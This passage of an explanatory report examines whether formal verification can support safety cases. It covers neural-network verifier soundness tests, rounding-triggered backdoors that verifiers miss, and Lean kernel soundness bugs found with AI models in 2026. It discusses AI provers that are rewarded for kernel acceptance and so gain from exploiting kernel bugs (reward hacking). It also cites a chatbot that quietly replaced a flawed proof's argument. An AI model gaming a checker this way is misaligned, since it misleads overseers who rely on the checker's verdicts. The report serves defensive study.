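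They gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem, running two of them with two ways of splitting a problem into cases and testing two versions of Marabou. The published results are percentages for each network. Converted into counts, the false verifications are:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 problems) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) | Other networks (148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
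| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported | 0 |

The counts are useful because some of the percentages are based on very few planted points. For one pooling network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have a false verification rate of 100%, but only one planted point in that network had survived the attacks.

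The errors in the pooling column have a single cause. An average pooling layer slides a small window over an image and replaces the contents with their average. The library auto_LiRPA, which computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, treated the window as if it always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different amount, so the library returned wrong bounds, without a warning. Its developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes two supposedly independent checks fail together. A developer who ran both tools on such a network would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

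Marabou's errors remain unexplained. Its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi again, this time with the part that handles quadratic constraints.

PyRAT reported no false verifications, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples, so it left all the problems that contained them undecided. It did verify some of the ordinary problems, including 25% of those on the simplest convolutional networks. A cautious or slow tool will look sound on this test even if it has a bug, because the bug shows only when the tool reaches a verdict.

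Zhou and colleagues measured this weakness by deliberately breaking two verifiers. They made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shrink their input ranges and internal bounds by an adjustable fraction, which is unsound however small the fraction. On four networks, the first false verification appeared only when the fraction reached 26% to 50%. When they instead made the tools skip cases during branch and bound, false verifications appeared only when the tools skipped 38% to 45% of the new cases at every step. Presumably a mildly broken verifier still ran out of time on such hard problems. Passing this test is therefore good evidence against gross errors but only weak evidence against subtle ones.

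The competition has since adopted the idea. In 2025 its regular track included a set of SoundnessBench problems, all of which have counterexamples, and another benchmark built from 100 logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. Each formula is converted into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Some entrants do not aim for soundness. SobolBox, which finished last of seven in 2025, samples inputs and refines the most extreme results. Its developer calls its verdicts that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who cites a competition result in a safety case should check which mode of the tool produced it.

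### Problems known to be true

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built 225 problems in which the property holds. They used nine constructions, each with a mathematical reason why no counterexample can exist. In one of them, the network computes pairs of values

z<sub>1</sub> = γ + w·(x − x<sub>0</sub>) and z<sub>2</sub> = γ − w·(x − x<sub>0</sub>),

where x<sub>0</sub> is the centre of the region, w is a list of weights and γ is a small positive number. The two values always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The score for the correct class is the smallest of these larger values over all the pairs, and every other class scores zero, so the correct class always wins. A verifier that bounds z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> separately has to allow for both being negative at once. It then makes the same mistake as interval bounds on the network that computed the distance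 between two inputs.

The results for five verifiers, with ten minutes per problem, were:

| Verifier | Correctly verified | Wrongly reported a violation | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers are false alarms. Many come from numerical tolerances, for example on problems where the region extends to 99.9% of the distance to the nearest misclassified input. This part of the study measures completeness. It cannot reveal a false verification, since a program that always returned "verified" would score 225 out of 225. The study uses the planted counterexamples to test soundness.

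Some of the 225 labels are less secure than others. For 22 problems about networks that compute polynomials, the last step was a heuristic check, a numerical search for a violation from 50 random starting points. When the search found none, Troxell and colleagues labelled the property true without a proof. α,β-CROWN later verified 16 of the 22, but it is one of the tools under test, so its results don't independently confirm the labels.

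The most serious finding came from a separate set of problems in which the region was slightly too large, so a counterexample existed. One popular verifier, which Troxell and colleagues do not name, returned "verified" for some of these. A verifier often has to rule out several possible failures, such as misclassifying a picture of a cat as a dog or as a fox. In one optional step, this verifier checked each possibility in turn but reported only the result of the last check. If it found a counterexample for "dog" and then none for "fox", it returned "verified". The developers have corrected the error.

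The planted counterexamples could not have revealed this bug, because those networks have only two classes and so only one way to be wrong. The dose claim can also fail in only one way, with a dose above 10 milligrams. If the hospital added a minimum dose to the specification, the claim could fail in two ways, and the bug could affect the verdict.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier free of such bugs can still be wrong about the network on the ward, because computers round. Szász and colleagues show that the order of additions matters as well as the number of digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, the standard high-precision format, the next number after 2<sup>53</sup> is 2<sup>53</sup> + 2. Under the usual rounding rule,

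(2<sup>53</sup> + 1) + 1 = 2<sup>53</sup>, but 2<sup>53</sup> + (1 + 1) = 2<sup>53</sup> + 2.

In the first sum, each 1 is too small to change the total and disappears. In the second, the ones combine first and survive.

Every neuron adds up a list of numbers, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. A verifier's bounds can exclude the result of a different order, even if it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose it computes 2<sup>53</sup> + 1 + 1 by adding the two ones first. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2<sup>53</sup> + 2. A computer that instead adds each 1 to 2<sup>53</sup> in turn gets 2<sup>53</sup>, which is outside the bounds.

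To show that the gap can matter, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. A backdoor changes a network's behaviour when some trigger is present, and here the trigger was the computing environment. In the hardest version, one neuron adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number such as 2<sup>53</sup>, then subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the huge number comes first, the ones are lost to rounding, the result is 0, and the rest of the network shifts its answer to a neighbouring class.

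The researchers built three backdoors that respond to the order of additions and others that respond to whether the arithmetic is 32-bit or 64-bit. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the backdoor inactive and only 0.11% with it active. On one graphics processor and library, whether the easiest order-based backdoor was active depended on whether the program classified images one at a time or ten at a time.

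They then ran eight verifiers on 100 images. The table gives the number of images that each verifier wrongly reported as safe:

| Verifier | Precision backdoor | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| MN-BaB | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| β-CROWN (three configurations) | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| GCP-CROWN | 97 | 0 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepPoly | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
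| RefinePoly | 97 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| DeepZ | 94 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| RefineZono | 97 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

All eight verifiers failed on the precision backdoor and on the hardest order-based backdoor. These totals are nearly the same as for the network without a backdoor, so the verifiers in effect certified the original network. Some of the zeros were due to luck. MIPVerify and MN-BaB, for example, did well on the easy version because their computations happened to trigger the backdoor.

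The tools also differ in how they handle their own rounding errors. DeepPoly and DeepZ add allowances for them, and MIPVerify rounds its intervals outward. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of the α,β-CROWN software, did not account for them in the version that Szász and colleagues tested. That version can therefore be wrong even about an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers.

These are deliberate attacks, and the hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, arguing that a sound verifier must cover every order that could occur. They also concede that weights as large as 2<sup>53</sup> are easy to spot, though an attacker could spread them over several layers. In an honest dose network with weights of ordinary size, rounding would probably change the dose by a tiny fraction of a milligram.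 The verifier's bounds of 9.6 and 9.9 milligrams leave room for that. The hospital would need a stronger argument if the bound were 9.9999999 milligrams or if it had no reason to trust the network's supplier.

### Certificates, exact arithmetic and the deployed build

One remedy for bugs is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. For the network that computes the distance between x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, the certificate would list the two cases of the branch-and-bound proof, each with the inequalities that prove it. When x<sub>1</sub> is at least x<sub>2</sub>, for example, the output is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, and adding the input limits x<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1 and −x<sub>2</sub> ≤ 0 shows that the output is at most 1. The checker only needs to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the inequalities add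 up to the claimed bound, regardless of how the verifier found them.

A good proof checker would have caught most of the errors in this section. It would have rejected an "infeasible" result from Gurobi that came without supporting inequalities, and it would have noticed the missing proof for "dog". To catch the pooling error, it would have to work out each layer's meaning from the network file rather than from the verifier's library. Isac and colleagues described a proof-producing verifier in 2022, but *SoundnessBench* notes that such proofs are tied to a particular base verifier. Developers of other tools would have to add proof production themselves. Proofs also grow with the number of cases, and the checker must itself be correct.

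A certificate about exact real numbers doesn't rule out rounding errors in the deployed network, even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, because the computer running the network will still round. Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculation but slightly widens the bounds, which produces a few more "unknown" results. Szász and colleagues prove that it also covers the deployed network if the verifier performs the additions in the same order and with the same precision as the deployed program. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that this problem is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find that order.

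The practical course is to fix the deployed build and verify that. The developer specifies the processor, the library, the precision, the number of inputs per batch and the order of additions, and makes sure that none of them varies from run to run. The developer must repeat the verification whenever one of them changes, even through a routine software update. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and lets the verifier bound rounding errors. A dose network with three inputs can run in a fixed order on a single processor core with no noticeable delay. Large networks get their speed from splitting additions among many cores, so a fixed order would probably slow them down considerably.

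A more direct method is to verify the code that the ward will run, including the arithmetic it actually uses, but general-purpose software verifiers are not yet reliable enough on neural network code.

### The error rate on ordinary networks

A safety case needs an estimate of how often "verified" is false for networks like the one in the hospital, and none of these experiments provides one. Marabou's 2023 version gave false verifications on 29 of 206 problems, but this 14% rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues made every one of those properties false, whereas the property a developer submits for a carefully trained network is usually true. If all the properties submitted to a verifier were true, even a badly broken verifier would never give a false verification.

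The errors are also not independent. α,β-CROWN's false verifications on the pooling networks come from one mistaken assumption, which affects all networks whose pooling window moves by a different amount from its width, and no others. The number of these errors therefore depends on how many such networks the test included. The dose network has no pooling layers, so this bug could not have affected it. No verifier gave a false verification on the 137 planted problems about plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. This is mildly reassuring for the hospital, although the tools left most of those problems undecided.

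Measuring a verifier's error rate directly would require the true answers for a large sample of ordinary networks. If a network has few possible inputs, a computer can find the answer by trying them all. For other networks, the best available source of true answers would be certificates, but a developer who has a certificate for their network no longer needs the error rate.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that others use their method to train new networks with planted counterexamples. The hospital's developer could use it for a narrower test by training several copies of the dose network, each with one hidden counterexample, a patient who receives 14 milligrams. The developer would then run the same version of the verifier on them with the same settings. A single "verified" result on these copies would disqualify the verifier. If there were none, and the verifier had also verified some copies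 without a hidden patient, the developer would know that it had not made a gross error on networks of that shape.

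## False proofs accepted by proof assistants

Few neural network verifiers have a separate program that checks their proofs, but mathematicians have used such programs for decades. A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the rules of logic. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025). Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

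People also use proof assistants to verify software. The hospital's order claim could be verified this way, because the program that parses orders is ordinary code. The developer could translate the program into Lean, state that no sequence of orders makes it pass on a dose above 10 milligrams, and have an AI system write the proof. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes this procedure for cryptographic code in an Ethereum Foundation project. The paper states that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean checks every proof, but Lean accepted an invalid proof two months later.

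### How a kernel confines trust

Most of a proof assistant is software that helps people write proofs. It fills in details the author left out, searches for missing steps and runs small programs, called metaprograms, that build proofs automatically. This software is complicated and likely to contain bugs, so Lean turns its output into a proof term, a complete record of the proof in a very simple language. Lean then passes the proof term to the kernel, the only part of the system that determines whether the proof is valid.

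In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the object and compares it with the statement. For example, Lean has a basic object that proves any statement of the form "a = a". If someone offers it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel computes the left side, gets 4 = 4 and accepts the proof. If a buggy search procedure offers the same object as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel gets 4 = 5 and rejects the proof. A bug outside the kernel can therefore waste the author's time, but it should never make the kernel accept a false statement.

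Isabelle and HOL Light use an older design by the computer scientist Robin Milner, which doesn't need to store proofs. A theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, so other code can't forge one. Each of these functions applies one rule of logic. The drawback is that there is no record of the proof for a second program to check.

In both designs, everything depends on the kernel. Logicians write False for a statement that has no proof, such as 0 = 1. If a bug lets someone prove it, every other statement follows. Suppose the hospital's program passes on a dose of 14 milligrams. From 0 = 1 one can derive

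14 = 14 × 1 = 14 × 0 = 0,

and 0 is below the limit of 10. The same trick works for any dose, so the order claim now has a proof that the kernel accepts, whatever the program does.

A proof of False implies any theorem, but someone has to construct that proof, and the known constructions are too contrived to turn up in ordinary mathematics. The pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, by contrast, affected only networks with a certain kind of layer, but did so without anyone intending it.

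### The bugs of 2026

Until 2026, people found about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. In March 2026, the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 look for more, with tips from experts on where to search. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq. Stérin also had it search three Lean kernels. It found two proofs of False in nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

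That search found nothing, but others had succeeded by the summer. On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the bug was mild because exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have tampered with the result by cruder means. The developers therefore recommend that anyone who distrusts a proof's author use comparator, a tool that exports the proof and checks it separately.

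The next bug also got past comparator. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

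Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define new types in terms of other types, and when these are nested, the kernel builds a simplified version to work with. Some parameters disappear in the simplification, and the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but because of an unrelated bug, it didn't confirm that a record was of the right type when a proof extracted a field from it. Kumar's proof used a parameter that the official kernel didn't check to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

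Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and the current version had already fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

The bug was an undermining defeater for anyone who had submitted Lean proofs as evidence of safety. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, points out that standards such as Common Criteria (for security products) and ISO 26262 (for cars) allow formal proofs as evidence. Proofs that rely on the faulty kernel would lack support until someone rechecks them with a repaired one. Rechecking mostly takes computing time, since the proofs still exist. By contrast, a developer who learns of a flaw in a red-teaming exercise usually has to repeat the exercise.

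In the days after Gopinathan's report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI began using the company's AI models to search the kernel more thoroughly. By August 1 they had found several programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Later in August they found three new ways to prove False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the repairs.

One of the three arose from a component that was sound but incomplete. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test never declares different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to identify equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the positive results and combined them, so after finding that A equals B and B equals C, it also treated A as equal to C. That inference is correct, but if the kernel compared A and C before it had stored those results, the test could fail and the kernel would treat them as different.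 A crafted input exploited this change of answer to create an inconsistent definition and derive a proof of False from it.

In another case, the kernel had to check whether a term was a proposition, because stricter rules apply to propositions. When it couldn't simplify the term's type far enough to tell, it treated the term as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it, so the proof could avoid the stricter rules.

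The last was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs. A counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, corrupting the kernel's data. During the same weeks, the developers replaced an old version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because its bugs could cause wrong results in Lean in rare cases.

Adding these to the list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) gives at least eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers repaired between July 22 and August 21. For most of them, it is known how the independent kernels behaved:

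| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters of nested types (the Collatz case) | Did not have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the proof through a bug of its own | Had the same bug |
| Programming mistakes that Selsam's search had found by August 1 | Caught all of them | Not reported |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
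| "Can't tell" treated as "not a proposition" | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Not affected | Not reported |

### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Finding bugs one at a time doesn't show when none are left. The alternative is to prove that a kernel never accepts a proof of False. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces two kernels with such proofs, which Lean's developers released in October.

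The first, con-leche, is written in Lean. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes Breitner's original idea, which was to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory, a simpler logical system. Every type would stand for a set, and every object of that type for a member of the set. When the checker replaced one expression with another, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same thing. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, because the checker had to construct these extra proofs each time.

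Con-leche has a proof that covers every run of its kernel in advance. It shows that whenever the kernel accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as sets, with False as the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one. Con-leche's proof adds nothing to the kernel's running time, and the kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

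The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- **The set theory is consistent.** By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof has to assume something.
- **The consistency proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Other kernels can check it too.
- **The compiler and runtime work correctly.** The proof is about con-leche's source code, and the computer runs a compiled version.

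Few mathematicians worry about the first assumption. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These are infinite sets too large for the standard axioms to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The order claim can be put in this form, so the hospital has little reason to worry about inaccessible cardinals.

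The last assumption is more of a practical concern because one of the August bugs was in the runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. This second kernel, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the two compilers or runtimes have the same bug, so a proof that passes both kernels is well protected against compiler and runtime bugs. But the kernels share the consistency proof and the definition of what it proves, so a mistake there would affect both.

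Verification would probably have caught the Collatz bug earlier. Carneiro had been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, but hadn't yet reached the part that deals with such types. De Moura says completing that part would have revealed the bug.

### Whether a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), he says he knows of no case where a second checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing complete proofs for a second checker takes a lot of memory, and in the Collatz case the second checker also accepted the false proof.

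In March, de Moura's post *Who Watches the Provers?* had already given a counterexample from 2022, when nanoda rejected an invalid proof that Lean's kernel accepted. There were more in August, when nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality bug. So de Moura is right that second checkers do catch such errors. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof.

Still, the August cases are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Selsam was looking for bugs and presumably knew that the proofs were invalid before anyone ran nanoda on them. The cases show that nanoda would have stopped the false proofs it rejected, which is what matters for a safety case, but they aren't examples of nanoda exposing an error in a proof that people believed. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs, and it isn't clear why two separately written kernels made the same mistake.

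The Collatz case also shows how two checkers can fail together without sharing a bug. A proof normally has to pass both checkers at every step, but the official kernel ignored part of this one, so the author could fill that part with whatever the other checker would accept. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns about this possibility. Two independent bugs seldom affect the same proof by accident, but someone who knows about both can exploit them in one proof.

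Paulson's other argument has held up better. The Collatz bug was in the Lean kernel's built-in rules for defining new types, including nested ones, and several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from a similar source. HOL Light builds such definitions outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in building them can't lead to a contradiction. This is tedious, but it keeps the kernel small. Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone who cares most about soundness.

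Paulson isn't sure why systems like Lean can't do the same, but to a large extent they can. Breitner wrote a tool called lean-inductive-models as a by-product of the abandoned checker. It uses five simple types to construct any type that a Lean user can define, and proves that the result follows the expected rules. It caught both exploits of the equality bug. Lean's developers are also working on simpler kernels, so the two sides may disagree less than their posts suggest.

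### Solvers without a kernel

Many program verifiers have no kernel and rely instead on a solver such as Z3. To check the order claim, a verifier would translate the program into a logical formula, add the condition that the dose passed on is above 10, and have the solver search for a solution, as Marabou did with Gurobi.

A solver simplifies formulas, splits them into cases and combines methods for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. If any of this code wrongly discards a solution, the verifier may accept a faulty program as safe. The trusted base is therefore the entire solver and the code that translates programs into formulas.

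Lean's recent release notes show what difference a kernel makes. Lean's automated procedures grind and lia do much of the same work as a solver. Grind had a bug in which it could treat two ways of writing the same number as two different numbers. Lean's kernel rejected the resulting proof, so the user saw an error message, whereas the same bug in a solver without a kernel could have led to a false verification. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists a similar repair for lia. Some solvers can write out a certificate for a separate program to check, which brings them closer to Lean's design.

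If a verifier produces no certificate, the remaining option is to test the verifier itself. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii explain why this is difficult for Alive2, a tool based on Z3 that checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve a program's behaviour. Alive2 can miss an alarm only when an optimisation is wrong, and LLVM, the compiler they used, rarely makes such mistakes.

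They therefore created wrong optimisations themselves. One method generates a random function, changes it slightly, then compiles and runs both versions. If the two behave differently, the pair becomes a test case on which Alive2 should report an error. Running the functions establishes the right answer without a solver. *SoundnessBench* applies the same idea by planting counterexamples.

So Lean accepting a proof is better evidence for the order claim than a bare solver reporting "verified", even after the events of 2026. The kernel bugs became news because they were rare and people could trace each one to a few lines of code. When someone discovers a bug in a large solver, it is much harder to tell which past verdicts it affects without rerunning them all.

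### Proofs from a system that gains by acceptance

Nearly all the proofs that Lean has accepted are proofs of true theorems. Con-leche accepts the whole of Mathlib, so if its assumptions hold, none of those theorems was accepted because of a kernel bug. These proofs come mostly from people who were trying to prove true statements, and when they make a mistake, the kernel usually rejects the faulty step. The three exploits from August all needed deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers say they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, not for people who check their own work.

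Developers who reward an AI prover for every proof the kernel accepts reward exploits as well as real proofs. The prover may find either when a statement is true, but only an exploit can succeed when the statement is false and the logic is consistent. Proofs from such a search are not a random sample of the proofs in Mathlib, so Mathlib's record is weak evidence of their reliability.

Suppose a developer submits 100 claims about programs, of which 90 are true, and the prover finds real proofs for 60. If the prover never uses exploits, the kernel accepts only those 60 claims, all of which are true. If the prover exploits a kernel bug whenever it fails to find a real proof, the kernel accepts all 100 claims, ten of which are false. The kernel has the same bug in both cases, but in the second, acceptance provides no evidence, because each claim has a 90% chance of being true both before and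 after the check.

An AI system that can exploit kernel bugs may not do so unless asked. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernels. But the models in the searches by Stérin, Hulin and Selsam were told to look for bugs. In December 2026, Breitner reported seeing no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, only publicity stunts that made it look that way.

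This is some reassurance, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed. The disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracted attention because it would have been a sensational result, and somebody found the flaw within three days. A proof that a hospital's order program respects its dose limit would surprise nobody, so a false one could stay in a safety case for years.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard argues in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean code from an AI system carries an important signal, but only after someone has carried out a series of tests, including a check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. He discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. He rejects both the view that the papers with Lean code must be correct and the view that the Lean check means little because kernels have bugs and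 AI systems look for shortcuts. Nobody had yet carried out the tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

To address the prover's incentive, the hospital's developer could hold back a kernel that the prover has never used in training or while searching for the proof, since the prover can't adapt to a checker whose verdicts it never sees. The developer could also remove the dose limit from a copy of the program and ask the prover for the same theorem about the copy. The theorem is false for the copy, so if the kernel accepts a proof, the prover has found an exploit. The developer should also run the final check in a separate process, with current versions of the kernels, and keep the proof so that others can recheck it when the next bug appears.

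Mathematicians had to make this kind of judgement on November 20, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in the time available. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof checkers nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean had accepted the proof. Nanoda took less than half an hour.

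The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The official kernel, both verified kernels, and several checkers that outsiders had written in other programming languages had all accepted the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, where experts had already examined it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves this statement. To pass all of these checks, a false proof would have needed an exploit that worked on every kernel, including two whose consistency proofs rule out the kind of bug behind the Collatz case.

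## Valid proofs that miss the safety claim

Mathlib already had a trusted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but the hospital's developer has to state the order claim from scratch. No kernel can check whether that statement is the one the hospital needs. Even a correct statement covers only the part of the system it describes, and the fault may lie elsewhere.

### Statements that differ from the claim

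In the Xena post about OpenAI's papers, Buzzard gives a short, incorrect Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup> is a counterexample. Lean accepts the incorrect version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it because it is false.

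That mistake would come to light as soon as someone attempted a proof. A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous. Suppose the hospital's developer stores doses as natural numbers and writes the order claim as

10 − dose ≥ 0.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 10 − 14 equals 0 and the inequality holds for every dose. An AI prover would prove it almost immediately, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

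*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a similar problem. A textbook defines a number as the smallest one with some property and then does simple algebra with it. If no number has the property, the definition is meaningless. But Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean still accepts the algebra.

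An expert can find such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. In October, Axiom Math's system proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

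This makes sense for one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof gives much less protection against loose definitions, which are the main worry for a safety claim. A loose definition lets extra groups onto the list, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes a valid Lean proof is of a different theorem from the one the paper is mainly about. Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. A safety case that cited the code as evidence for the main theorem would have an undercutting defeater, even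 though the Lean proof is valid.

### From prose to Lean

AI systems now do much of the translation from prose into Lean, but Lean's acceptance of a translation is weak evidence that the meaning was preserved. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the syntactically valid Lean statements failed a later check of their meaning.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. According to its paper, it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy, a reader in the Lean community, could not find a formalised statement in that book without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness but, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, had relied mainly on other AI systems. These may have been prone to the same mistakes as the systems that did the translating.

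Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true statement about x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)<sup>2</sup>, and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

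Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof uses a different infinite sum. A second estimate differs in both form and proof. Lean has checked the main theorem, so these differences do not cast doubt on it. The written proof still needs human referees because it differs from the one Lean checked, though Bastounis and colleagues do not claim to have found an error in it.

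The final statement usually matters most for a safety case, so it is often harmless if the Lean proof reaches that statement by a different argument from the written proof. The difference becomes a problem when someone relies on an intermediate result from the written proof. Suppose the written proof of the order claim mentions that the program rejects malformed orders before it reads the dose, and the team that maintains the ward's tablets relies on this and removes its own check. If the Lean proof used a different argument, nobody has proved that the program rejects malformed orders before reading the dose.

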